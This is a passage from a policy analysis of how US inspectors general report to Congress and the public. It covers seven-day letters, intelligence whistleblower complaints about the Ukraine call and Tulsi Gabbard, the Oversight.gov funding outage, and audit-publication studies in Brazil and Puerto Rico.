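The best count dates from 2011, when the Government Accountability Office reported in *Inspectors General* that only one of the 62 inspectors general it surveyed had used the letter. According to Federal News Network, the survey covered the three years from the start of fiscal year 2008, and no inspector general sent a letter between 1990 and mid-1998.

Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, thought inspectors general sent far too few seven-day letters. The inspector general of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had spent nearly a year investigating an $800,000 staff conference in Las Vegas before the story became public in April 2012. The agency's leaders knew about the investigation, but Congress did not. On 3 August 2012 Issa wrote to 73 inspectors general, asking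 whether they had sent any seven-day letters since January 2009 and whether they knew of serious problems that they had not reported to Congress.

The Transportation Department's inspector general, Calvin Scovel, replied three weeks later that his office had sent no seven-day letters. He added that it knew of no flagrant problem at the department that Congress had not heard about (DOT OIG, 2012). Since January 2009, the office had given testimony or statements to 31 committee hearings. It also briefed congressional staff on developing issues, telephoned and emailed them informally, and sent them a monthly digest of its work.

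Any newer count would have to include at least the two letters from EPA's inspector general. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Inspector General Act of 1978* (1988) found that EPA's first inspectors general had failed to insist on their independence. They had the same law on seven-day letters as Elkins and Sheehan, so the willingness to use it must depend partly on who holds the office and whom they have to deal with.

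### Deterrence or disuse

The inspectors general whom GAO surveyed said the numbers were low because agencies generally resolve the problem before a letter becomes necessary. On this view, an agency head who is warned of a letter hands over the records to avoid a committee hearing. Issa was less enthusiastic about this practice. If inspectors general use the letter mainly "to leverage agency leadership into taking action", he wrote, Congress never learns that there was a problem.

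The two EPA cases are not enough to show how well the threat of a seven-day letter works. Sheehan's draft of 24 October 2019 was such a threat, and it failed. But inspectors general don't send a letter when the threat succeeds, so nearly all the letters on record represent failed threats. A fair test would need a count of the drafts and warnings that they never had to follow up, but GAO's figure includes only the letters. The absence of letters from 1990 to 1998 is equally ambiguous, because there would have been none whether the threat always worked or had been forgotten.

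Deterrence explains less well why the inspector general did not send a letter about the Las Vegas conference, because the money was already gone and a threat could not have saved it. Uncertainty about when a problem merits a letter may have played a part. Paul Light, a professor of public service at New York University, wanted Congress to clarify that threshold in law. Donald Kettl of the University of Maryland defended holding back, saying in Government Executive's *Lawmaker seeks more frequent alerts from inspectors general* (2012) that investigators deserve "a careful quiet look" before suspicions become public and that early disclosure would reward people who make allegations to embarrass an agency.

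Kettl's concern is a sound reason for delay while the facts are in doubt. It has much less force in a dispute over access, where the inspector general already knows that somebody has refused. It is also a weak objection to Issa's proposal for the most sensitive cases, those involving national security, in which inspectors general would notify only the committee chairs and their senior opposition colleagues. But Issa also wanted a much lower threshold for notifying Congress. At a hearing in May he had suggested that anything significant enough to tell an agency head, even informally, should also reach Congress "in due course", according to Nextgov's *Issa demands IGs keep reform committee informed* (2012). Agency officials who knew this would have good reason to keep informal conversations with an inspector general short.

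Fear of damaging working relations may also deter inspectors general from sending a letter, since they rely on agency staff for routine help and the letter accuses those staff's superiors in front of Congress. The 2019 case only modestly supports this explanation. Sheehan accused the agency's lawyers of "recklessness", and they were hardly friendlier in return. But tempers had cooled by January 2020, when Jackson told Bogardus that he talked to the inspector general's staff "all the time". The risk to an inspector general's own job may now be a stronger deterrent. Nobody has proved that Joe Allen lost his post at the housing agency because of his planned letter to Congress, but the suspicion alone could make an acting inspector general hesitate.

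Scovel's reply suggests that seven-day letters are probably rare largely because inspectors general have many other ways to reach Congress, most of which cause less trouble. The letter is most useful when these channels fail. The clearest example is a refusal to provide information, which can prevent the office from finishing the report that Congress would otherwise receive. Both EPA letters fit this pattern.

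The effectiveness of a threat to tell Congress also depends on what Congress is likely to do. In 2013 and 2019 the opposition party controlled the House, and committee chairs took up both letters. A seven-day letter about the housing agency in 2026 would have gone to committees run by the President's party.

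## Urgent complaints in the intelligence agencies, 2019 and 2025–26

The letter accusing EPA's chief of staff of refusing to answer questions was public, but a complaint in the intelligence agencies may be too secret to publish. It may also accuse the official who has to send it to Congress. A separate procedure covers these complaints. In 2019 the procedure failed because government lawyers decided that it did not cover a complaint about President Trump. In 2025 a complaint about the Director of National Intelligence stalled at a step that has no deadline.

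### The procedure for an urgent concern

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates 18 intelligence agencies. The president appoints the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works in the director's office. An employee or contractor who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" can report it to this inspector general under section 3033(k)(5) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

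An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of the law in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. Such a problem must be a matter of national security and more than a disagreement about policy. The term also covers lying to Congress about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity, deliberately withholding such a fact, and punishing an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

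The main route to Congress has two deadlines:

1. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, starting when the employee confirms that he or she intends to report it to Congress. The inspector general then sends the complaint and the finding to the director.
2. The director has seven calendar days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and may add comments.

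If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not send it to the director accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first go through the inspector general to give the director a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact them, and to get the director's instructions on how to do so securely. The employee must follow those instructions.

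The director has no deadline for giving these directions, so a complaint that the inspector general doubts can wait indefinitely. The director can delay such a complaint by not replying, even if it is about the director. A complaint that the inspector general finds credible should reach Congress within 21 days. The employee may also be unable to go to court, because the section bars judicial review of any action the director or the inspector general takes under the procedure.

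Since 2014, complainants have also had the right to tell members of the intelligence committees or their staff, without anyone's approval, that they submitted a complaint and when. This right does not cover the complaint's contents.

### The complaint about the call with Ukraine

On 12 August 2019 the inspector general's office received a complaint about a telephone call between President Trump and the President of Ukraine. The complainant had not been on the call but had heard about it from White House officials, who described statements that the complainant took as pressure on Ukraine's president to help Trump win re-election.

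Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, took the full 14 days to assess the complaint. He noted signs of "an arguable political bias" by the complainant in favour of a rival candidate but still found the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director, who had until 2 September to forward it.

Maguire's office instead asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether he had to. The lawyers answered on 3 September that he did not. Three weeks later they published an unclassified version of their reasoning, *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), which also summarises Atkinson's argument.

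At the time, an urgent concern had to relate to an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the director. Atkinson argued that the call met this test because the intelligence agencies, under the director, protect the country against foreign interference in elections. Trump had ordered the director to report on any such interference within 45 days after a federal election. Atkinson added that a senior official who sought foreign help in an election could be exposed to serious counterintelligence risks.

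The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the call was diplomacy and involved no intelligence activity. The President is not a member of the intelligence community, and the complaint accused nobody who was. The office saw the inspector general's job as "to watch the watchers" and not to investigate foreign threats. It concluded that the complaint fell outside the definition, so the procedure and its seven-day deadline did not apply. It said a possible crime should instead be referred to the Justice Department, whose Criminal Division already had the complaint.

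The lawyers had a respectable case under the wording then in force. Atkinson's argument could have turned almost any misconduct involving a foreign government into an intelligence matter. But their conclusion meant that the director could ask government lawyers to overrule an inspector general's finding that a complaint was urgent. The alternative they offered kept the complaint inside the executive branch, headed by the president the complaint accused.

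Atkinson wrote to the intelligence committees on 9 September that he had received a complaint he considered credible and urgent, and that Maguire had not forwarded it. He did not disclose what it alleged. The Democratic chairman of the House intelligence committee subpoenaed the complaint. The committees received it on 25 September, 44 days after it was filed, and the House committee published a redacted version the next day. By then the House had begun the inquiry that led to Trump's first impeachment.

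### Changes in the law since 2019

The Congressional Research Service (2021) noted that the whistleblower laws left unsettled who has the final say on what counts as an urgent concern. In March 2022, Congress gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide. In December 2022, it widened the definition so that an urgent concern no longer has to fall under the director's authority or involve classified information, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*.

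If the 2019 complaint were filed today, the Justice Department's lawyers could still argue that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, but the director could not use that argument to withhold a complaint that the inspector general had found urgent and credible. The executive branch could still object on constitutional grounds. The 2019 opinion noted the Justice Department's long-standing doubts that Congress can require subordinate officials to disclose classified information to its committees, but did not need to resolve them.

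In December 2024 Congress changed the start of the 14-day period, which used to run from the day the inspector general received the complaint. The same law extended the procedure to former employees whose complaints concern their time in the job. None of these amendments set a deadline for the director's security directions.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In spring 2025 an intelligence employee complained about Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence. According to *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), from the employee's lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, the employee first sent a one-page complaint in mid-April and completed the submission on 21 May. The complaint made two allegations. The first was that officials had limited who could see a very secret report for political ends. The second was that lawyers at one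 of the intelligence agencies, also for political reasons, had not told the Justice Department about a possible crime.

The intelligence came from an intercepted call in which two foreign nationals discussed someone close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. Andrew Bakaj, one of the employee's lawyers, said Gabbard had taken a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the National Security Agency to send the details only to her. An intelligence official told CBS News that analysts could not tell whether the conversation was gossip or deliberate misinformation. Gabbard has denied wrongdoing.

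On 4 June, the fourteenth day, acting inspector general Tamara Johnson found that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible. Her finding allowed the employee to approach the committees directly. On 6 June, Johnson's office sent word of the finding, the employee gave notice of the plan to approach the committees, and Johnson's counsel asked Gabbard's acting general counsel for security directions.

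Three days later Johnson received new evidence and issued a second finding. She now found that the first allegation did not appear credible, and she still could not assess the second. Her office closed the complaint that month without investigating further. The second finding did not affect the employee's right to go to Congress, as her successor later confirmed. The lawyers say they did not learn of the second finding until February 2026, although the procedure requires the inspector general to tell a complainant about each action within three days.

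The inspector general's office asked for the security directions at least once a month but did not receive them. Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, continued the requests after becoming inspector general in October. On 30 January 2026, Gabbard approved a disclosure to a small group in Congress. Fox hand-carried the complaint to Congress on the evening of 2 February, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, dates the viewing to the following day. By then, more than eight months had passed since the employee completed the complaint.

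Gabbard gave her approval three days before The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence on 2 February. The newspaper's enquiries before publication might have prompted her approval.

### The reasons for the delay

Fox attributed the delay to the difficulty of classifying the complaint, a 43-day government shutdown and changes of leadership in Gabbard's office. The shutdown began in October, almost four months after the request for directions, so it explains only part of the wait. The classification problem was real. Fox wrote that the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had received with an urgent complaint, and that only one earlier case, in 2020, had needed hand delivery. But that case suggests the office knew how to deliver such material.

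Martina reports in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress* that Gabbard said nobody told her until 4 December that she had to issue directions, and that she then took "immediate action". Whistleblower Aid had addressed a letter to her on 21 November asking for directions, but it went through the inspector general's office and may not have reached her at once. She gave her approval 57 days after 4 December. Even if her own lawyers had not told her about the request, the employee was no better off, because it had gone to the office responsible for answering it.

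Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the law required Gabbard to give Congress the complaint within 21 days. Gabbard replied that this limit applies only when the inspector general finds a complaint both urgent and apparently credible. Her reading is the better one, because employees would have little need to go to the committees directly if the director had to forward doubtful complaints anyway. But her reading makes the missing directions more important, because without them the employee could not take the contents to the committees under this procedure.

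Gabbard's general counsel, Jack Dever, pointed out that the law sets no time limit for directions. He also argued that hand delivery had satisfied the duty to notify Congress, and that the employee could now tell Congress only about the "fact of" the complaint. According to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026), the general counsel's office warned Bakaj that he or his client could face criminal charges if they disclosed classified information in a briefing.

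Whistleblower Aid conceded that Dever might be "technically correct" about the time limit but said no reasonable person would think the director could wait for ever. Its lawyers had a stronger argument about the "fact of" the complaint, because the right to announce that a complaint exists and the right to take its contents to the committees are in separate paragraphs, and neither limits the other. The lawyers threatened to sue, but the bar on judicial review would be a serious obstacle. They might avoid it by arguing that failing to give directions is not an "action taken" by the director.

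In a letter dated 24 February, Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote that Gabbard had still not given the employee directions (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Warner and Himes (2026) addressed a letter in June to an acting director, so Gabbard was no longer running the office by then, and the duty to give directions belongs to whoever holds the post.

### What the Gang of Eight could read

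Fox took the complaint to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both houses and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. Several members and staff read it and had to return it, and Gabbard's office did not let them take notes. They also received Johnson's two findings.

Showing secret complaints to a small, security-cleared audience is sensible because it lets people outside the executive branch examine allegations that nobody could safely publish. Fox wrote that the agency behind the intelligence report would ordinarily have allowed these eight people only oral briefings, so by that standard their access to the complaint was generous.

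But section 3033 gives the complainant access to the intelligence committees, not just to their leaders. The smaller group that received the complaint got a heavily redacted version, without the full intelligence report behind it. Gabbard's office told congressional staff on 13 February that it could not provide the unredacted report because of executive privilege, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Locks Down Whistleblower Complaint Against Tulsi Gabbard*. Executive privilege is the President's claimed right to keep certain communications within the executive branch confidential. Warner and Himes said that using it to withhold an intelligence report was unprecedented, and asked whether Trump had personally asserted it.

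Showing a document only to cleared readers under supervision can address the risk that secrets will spread. It cannot overcome a claim of executive privilege, which is a reason for keeping information from Congress itself. Whistleblower Aid argued that nothing in section 3033 lets a director use classification or privilege to redact a complaint on its way to Congress. The section contains no such power, but a President would claim privilege under the Constitution, not the statute.

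Warner said that with so much redacted, he could not judge whether the complaint was credible. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, read it and said he agreed with Johnson's earlier conclusion that the complaint was not credible, though she had reached that conclusion only about the first allegation. Because few people had read the complaint and its text was not published, the public had to rely mostly on statements from politicians who disagreed along party lines.

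### Notice without the contents

Congress did not know about the complaint against Gabbard until November 2025, when Bakaj shared his letter to her with the committees, according to The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Hides Whistleblower Report Against Her in Safe*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. By then the complaint had been complete for six months. In 2019, Atkinson's notice reached the committees four weeks after that year's complaint arrived.

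Notice of this kind is hard to oppose on security grounds, because the existence and date of a complaint need not reveal any intelligence. A committee also learns from it what to ask for. As with the seven-day letters, whether the committee gets the complaint depends largely on which party is in control. In late 2025 Democratic staff tried to find out what the new complaint said, but their party no longer had a chairman who could subpoena it, and the Gang of Eight did not see it until February.

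The employee could have given notice in May without waiting for directions, and the inspector general probably could have too. Section 3033 requires the inspector general to report to the committees immediately if he or she cannot resolve a difference with the director that affects the office's duties. Johnson or Fox could have said that an unanswered request was not yet a "difference", particularly after Gabbard promised in December to answer it, but that excuse became weaker with each monthly reminder. The law lets the inspector general decide when to stop asking the director and tell Congress, and the reminders went on from June until the winter.

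## Publishing audit findings in the United States and Brazil

The eight members of Congress who could read the complaint against Tulsi Gabbard saw a heavily redacted copy, and the public saw none of it. Most of what inspectors general write contains no such secrets, and federal law requires them to put much of it on a public website within three days of finishing it. In October 2025, many of those websites went offline because the White House budget office withheld their funding. Some of the best evidence on whether publication changes anyone's behaviour comes from audits of mayors in Brazil and Puerto Rico.

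### The three-day rule

Under section 420(b) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the Congressional Research Service explains, an inspector general must post each audit, inspection or evaluation report on the office's website within three days of giving the agency head the final version. Section 404(e) of the same title sets the same deadline for any "document making a recommendation for corrective action", including one that is not such a report, such as a two-page memorandum telling an agency to change its passwords. Only section 420(b) covers an audit that makes no recommendations.

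A report on the investigation of a single official may not be covered by either rule if it contains no recommendation. The office can still choose to publish it. If the official is senior and the office keeps the report private, the office must at least describe the case in its semiannual report.

Under section 404(e), the document must go to the congressional committees and to any outside person or body whose request led to the recommendation. Three members of Congress had requested the EPA audit in which Ryan Jackson refused to name his source, so they were entitled to any resulting recommendation.

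Until December 2022, the semiannual report also had to list older audits on which the agency had not commented within 60 days of receiving them, so Congress could see which agencies were slow to respond. The amendments passed that month removed this requirement.

The two rules clearly bind the 63 inspectors general whom the 1978 Act governs. The other seven have no explicit duty to post individual audits. Three of them, at the CIA, the Government Accountability Office and the intelligence community as a whole, have no explicit duty to post recommendations either. The Congressional Research Service finds the law unclear on whether the remaining four must post recommendations. Without a firm rule, practice varies. The Government Accountability Office's inspector general posts audits and inspections, while the website of the Capitol Police's inspector general lists only peer reviews, which are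 checks of one inspector general's office by another.

### What an inspector general may not publish

The one exception in section 404(e) is that it does not authorise an inspector general to publish information "otherwise prohibited from disclosure by law". Section 405(f), which covers the semiannual report and the seven-day letter, has a similar limit that also applies to classified information and ongoing criminal investigations. It allows publication of details of an investigation that are already in a public record. An inspector general could therefore describe a fraud case after prosecutors have filed a public indictment, but would have to leave out evidence that is not in the indictment.

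These clauses limit what inspectors general may publish, but they do not let the agency head cut passages at will. An agency head who objects to a passage must cite a law or an executive order. It is not enough that the passage is embarrassing or that the agency still disputes it. The objection is easiest to make when the subject is national security, because the agency's own officials often decide what to classify. An inspector general who suspects that officials classified a passage to hide a mistake still cannot publish it.

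Other laws restrict the disclosure of trade secrets, which neither section mentions. The main one is the federal Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for government employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An inspector general can ordinarily report that a contractor overcharged the government by $12 million, but may have to leave out the contractor's pricing formula.

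The exception in section 404(e) covers information, not whole documents, so the natural reading is that the office should remove the protected passages and post the rest. The Defense Department's inspector general did this with a January 2018 report on American and allied efforts to train the Afghan Air Force.

### Companies named in a report

An agency can comment on an inspector general's findings about it, but until December 2022 the Act gave no such right to a company mentioned in the same report. Congress then gave businesses and non-governmental organisations a right to respond. If an audit, evaluation or other non-investigative report specifically identifies such an organisation, even if it is not the subject of the report, the inspector general must notify it. The organisation then has 30 days to send a written response, and the inspector general must attach the response to the report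 and publish the combined version online.

The 30 days start when the office publishes the report, so a company cannot use its right of reply to delay publication. But journalists may repeat an accusation weeks before the company's reply appears, and few are likely to go back for the updated version. Requiring the office to wait for the reply would treat companies more fairly, but it would also give every company a month to lobby against the report or look for a court that might stop it. The provision does not prevent an inspector general from showing a company the relevant passages in advance.

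The company may use its response only to clarify or add context to the passages that name it. The inspector general must check the response for classified and other non-public information and redact it if necessary, since the company might otherwise reveal information the office had left out.

A company loses the right of reply if it refused to give the inspector general information or assistance while the office was preparing the report. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but the law does not define a refusal. If a company handed over a thousand documents but withheld ten because they contained legal advice, the inspector general would have to decide whether that counted as a refusal. The inspector general would have a conflict of interest in deciding, because the company's reply might criticise the inspector general's work.

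For 30 days after the law took effect, any company named in a report prepared since the beginning of 2019 could also ask to respond in the same way. The right has never covered reports of investigations, although an accusation of fraud may damage a company far more than an unfavourable audit.

### One version for the public and another for Congress

Redaction makes a document harder to trust because readers cannot tell whether the hidden passages needed to be secret. In 2008, Congress addressed this problem for large government contracts by requiring two versions of the same document. Each inspector general's semiannual report must include an annex listing completed contract audits with significant findings, along with a brief description of the findings and the sums involved. A finding is significant if the auditors question more than $10 million in costs, or if the inspector general decides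 it is significant for another reason.

The public version may omit anything that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from release, including trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The inspector general must mark each omission and send the complete annex to the congressional committees within seven days of issuing the semiannual report.

In a hypothetical case, auditors find in August that an aircraft manufacturer has charged the Defense Department $12 million for labour that its records do not support. The inspector general issues the semiannual report on 31 October. The public annex names the audit and gives the $12 million figure, but has a marked gap in place of the company's hourly labour rates, which competitors could use to underbid it. By 7 November the unredacted annex must reach the House and Senate committees on government oversight, appropriations and the armed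 services, and the committees with primary responsibility for the department.

On 10 November a senator who leads the minority party on one of those committees asks in writing for the audit itself. The department must send a full copy by 24 November, with the passages exempt from public release marked so that the senator knows what not to repeat in a hearing.

Committee members who have both versions can compare them and see whether the cuts protect the company's rates or hide that department officials ignored the overcharging. An official who knows that the committees will compare the versions has less reason to cut too much.

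The contract-audit rule is also stronger in two ways than the procedures for seven-day letters and urgent concerns. The inspector general sends the unredacted annex directly rather than through the agency head. The senior minority member of each committee, as well as the chair, has the right to demand the full audit. Mark Warner and Jim Himes had no comparable right to the intelligence report in the Gabbard case.

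The 2008 law does not override the rules on handling classified information, and it sets no penalty for a department that misses the 14-day deadline. The public also has to rely on politicians who have seen the full version but may not be free to explain its contents. Even so, the arrangement shows that a watchdog can protect commercial secrets and still tell an outside body the truth. The objection that it cannot do both also comes up when AI developers redact their own risk reports.

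### The Oversight.gov outage

An inspector general needs a working website to follow the three-day rule. By September 2025 at least 28 offices had moved their sites to the platform behind Oversight.gov, the shared online archive of inspectors general's reports. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, to which they all belong, launched the archive in October 2017, and a 2020 law requires the council to maintain it. The archive held more than 34,000 reports, according to Government Executive (2025).

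The council gets most of its money from its members, who each contribute a share of their budgets. The contributions go into a fund that does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so the council can normally keep working when Congress fails to pass a budget. But a federal agency may spend only money that the White House budget office has "apportioned", or released for use, and an official who spends more can face discipline or prosecution.

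Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed with two other groups over the funding, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. On 26 September the budget office told the council that it had made a "policy decision" to release nothing for the fiscal year beginning 1 October. The council's fund contained at least $27 million at the time, but the council could not legally spend it, so it sent its staff home and took its websites down. The federal government shutdown that also began on 1 October, for lack of a budget, was not the cause.

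A budget office spokesperson said that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. This was a poor reason to close the council, though some inspectors general may well deserve criticism, because the council's Integrity Committee investigates complaints against them. The committee received 3,471 messages in fiscal year 2024, which led to 141 cases. The cut also took down the committee's online complaint form, which made it harder to report the kind of misconduct the budget office had alleged.

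Accounts differ on how many inspectors general's sites went down. MeriTalk reported the same outage message on 28 sites, while Government Executive counted at least 15 of the 28 as offline. Some offices may have found another host between the two counts. Defense One (2025) listed the sites for the Departments of Justice, Education, Agriculture, Interior and Veterans Affairs and several smaller agencies among those affected.

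The outage affected incoming information as well as published reports, because many of the missing sites told people how to report fraud or abuse. *The Administration's Latest Attack on Oversight*, published by POGO, a watchdog group and one of the plaintiffs, noted that the Veterans Affairs hotline alone receives a reported 30,000 to 40,000 contacts a year. An inspector general who receives fewer tips will eventually have less to publish, even after the website comes back.

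Outsiders repaired some of the damage. A House Judiciary website listed hotline contacts for more than 20 offices, according to Government Executive. Brookings' *As oversight weakens, protecting IRS data is essential* (2025) reported that researchers had saved the website of the inspector general who oversees the tax authorities and offered it as a download. These copies preserved old reports, but inspectors general could not use them to post new ones.

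The legal duty to publish continued throughout. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited section 420(b) when she urged the budget office to release the money. But the three-day rule imposes a duty on inspectors general without specifying who must pay for it. An inspector general whose site was down could finish an audit and send it to the agency head and the committees, but be unable to post it on the usual site through no fault of the office. Delivery to Congress was less at risk because it needs only an email or a messenger.

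### How the money came back

Two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, had objected before the sites went down, asking the budget office in a letter of 29 September to explain and reverse its decision (Collins and Grassley, 2025). The office released $4,287,000 on 18 November, after 48 days without funding. Thompson Grants' *IG, GAO Websites Running Again* reported that Oversight.gov and several inspectors general's sites appeared to be working fully again, and credited the senators' letters.

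The lawsuit suggests another explanation. The budget office released the money only for salaries, expenses and other legally required payments up to 30 January 2026. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) noted that the agreement that had ended the government shutdown would expire on the same day. That agreement barred agencies from laying off staff before then, so the budget office may have concluded that it had to keep paying the council's employees. The matching dates make this explanation the more persuasive one, though pressure from two senior members of the President's party may have helped.

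The plaintiffs sued in December because the council still could not access about $24 million. They argue that federal law allows the budget office to hold money in reserve only for unforeseen needs, for savings or where a statute specifically says so, and not because it disapproves of inspectors general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* lists the case as ongoing. The plaintiffs expected the sites to go offline again after 30 January. Any outage was temporary, because the Congressional Research Service still described Oversight.gov as a searchable database in August 2026.

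Its future is also uncertain because, shortly before the August recess in 2026, the House oversight committee approved a bill to abolish the council and give its work to the budget office. The full House had not scheduled the bill by 24 September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group opposes the bill and warns that it would expose inspectors general to White House interference. A senior budget official already serves as the council's executive chair, but its members elect one of their own as chairperson. Under the bill, the budget office, which had cut off the archive's funding, would run the archive.

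The outage lasted less than two months and, as far as the published accounts show, destroyed no reports. It would have had less effect if the law had required a second copy of each report to be kept outside the budget office's control, such as at the Library of Congress. The housing agency's director could weaken the inspector general by cutting the inspector general's budget. The executive branch could shut down the council's shared website even though the council's members had already paid for it.

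### Brazil's audit lottery

A published report may have no effect because nobody reads it or because its readers cannot act on it. Brazil offers an unusually good test of what publication does. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. The auditors worked for the federal comptroller's office, not for the mayors they examined. The government published their findings and sent them to prosecutors and local legislators.

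In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the lottery to study 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for re-election in October 2004. The government released the audit findings for 205 of them before the election and for the other 168 afterwards. Since the lottery decided which municipalities the auditors visited and when, the two groups should have been similar in other respects. Ferraz and Finan could therefore compare mayors who had the same number of recorded corruption violations but differed in whether voters could know about them before the election.

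Publishing audit results before the election made little difference to mayors' chances of re-election on average, because it hurt some mayors and helped others. For mayors with two recorded violations, it reduced the probability of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or 17 per cent, and by about 11 percentage points if the municipality also had a local radio station. Where there was a station, mayors whose audits found no corruption did better when the results came out before the vote.

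The radio result is less certain than the main one because the lottery did not decide which towns had stations. A town with a station may also have better-educated voters or a stronger opposition party, and researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure. The result is still plausible, because few voters would read an auditor's report on a government website but many could hear about it on the radio.

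This study measured votes, not whether mayors became more honest. Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan examined honesty in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018). The government had repeated the lottery many times and drawn some municipalities more than once, so the paper could compare the corruption auditors found in municipalities with and without an earlier audit. By then the programme had carried out more than 2,000 audits, though only a minority of municipalities had been audited twice.

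An earlier audit reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent and made later legal action about 20 per cent more likely. Most of the reduction came from fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution, according to a model of how mayors weigh the gains from corruption against its risks.

The 8 per cent figure combines the effects of a visit from federal auditors, a referral to prosecutors and public exposure, because municipalities with an earlier audit had received all three and the comparison group had received none. A secret audit followed by a prosecution might have worked nearly as well. The 2008 study isolates the effect of publication, because both groups were audited, but it measures election results, so neither study alone shows how much publication improves officials' honesty.

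### Timing in Puerto Rico

Gustavo Bobonis, Luis Cámara Fuertes and Rainer Schwabe came closer to that question in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (2016). Puerto Rico's comptroller repeatedly audits the island's municipal governments and publishes the results. The audits rotate on a schedule that isn't arranged around elections, so some reports come out shortly before a vote and others too late to influence it. The researchers followed the same municipalities through successive audits to see whether the timing mattered.

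Auditors found considerably less corruption in municipalities whose reports came out before an election. In an earlier working paper, the three researchers estimated the difference at about 67 per cent. The likely reason is that mayors could anticipate when the report would appear and behaved better if voters would see it in time. Voters in the municipalities with pre-election reports also re-elected their mayors more often.

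The improvement did not last into the next round of audits, when these municipalities had no less corruption than the ones whose earlier reports had come out too late. The researchers concluded that timely audits helped voters choose politicians who responded to scrutiny, but that these politicians remained corruptible. They had less reason to restrain themselves when the next report would not appear before an election.

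This seems to conflict with the Brazilian finding that an earlier audit reduced later corruption, but the two studies made different comparisons. In Puerto Rico, every municipality expected regular audits and only the timing varied. In Brazil, a first audit may have persuaded a mayor that federal auditors could actually come and that prosecutors would follow. A reputation for enforcement can last beyond one election campaign more easily than fear of a single news story can. On this reading, publication works best when it is repeated and reaches people before they make a decision.

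### Why the results may not carry over to companies

A mayor seeking another term faces voters on a fixed date, and they can remove the mayor without anyone's permission. A company's customers and investors have no fixed date for judging it. Customers may have signed long contracts or may care more about price, and a few founders or large investors may control enough votes to ignore the rest. Publication could still affect a company through its regulators, employees or lenders, but a 7-point fall in a mayor's chance of re-election does not measure how strongly any of them would react.

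The explanation based on legal consequences is more relevant to companies, which also fear lawsuits and fines. But Brazilian mayors were breaking existing laws against fraud and theft. If no law prohibits a risky decision, prosecutors cannot act on a published report about it. The 20 per cent rise in legal action depended on courts and police as well as on the audits.

Companies that publish voluntarily can also withdraw, pick their auditors and limit what the auditors examine, none of which a Brazilian mayor could do under the lottery. The companies most willing to publish may be those with the least to hide, so researchers would learn little about the effects of publication by simply comparing companies that publish with companies that do not.

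Auditors can count false invoices and missing school meals with some confidence, but judging whether a product might cause serious harm involves more guesswork, and two competent teams may disagree. In Brazil, mayors benefited from a clean report when local radio could spread the news. Publication could similarly reward a company whose weak tests failed to find a danger. Publishing the details of a security weakness can also help an attacker, a risk that hardly arises with a mayor's invoices.

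## Auditors and lawyers who must report a company's wrongdoing

A company has no inspector general, but if it sells shares to the public, securities law requires its outside auditor and its lawyers to report serious problems to a higher authority. The auditor, the accounting firm that checks the company's financial statements, must in some cases report a problem to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The lawyers must report evidence of wrongdoing to the company's directors if executives do not deal with it. They may also report it to the SEC, but are not required to. In 2002 the SEC proposed requiring lawyers to signal such problems to it, but set the proposal aside after lawyers objected.

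### Section 10A step by step

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995, through a law that also made it harder for defrauded investors to sue companies and their accountants. According to a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003), members of Congress Ron Wyden and Ed Markey sponsored the section to improve the detection of fraud.

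Under the U.S. Code, an audit must include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that would have a direct and material effect on the accounts. "Material" roughly means important enough to matter to an investor. An "illegal act" is anything that violates a law or a binding regulation, so a bribe or the unlawful dumping of waste counts as well as false accounting. When an auditor learns that an illegal act may have occurred, the procedure has five steps:

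1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable. The auditor also makes sure that the audit committee, a group of independent directors, knows about it.
3. If the company does not deal with a material problem, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board.
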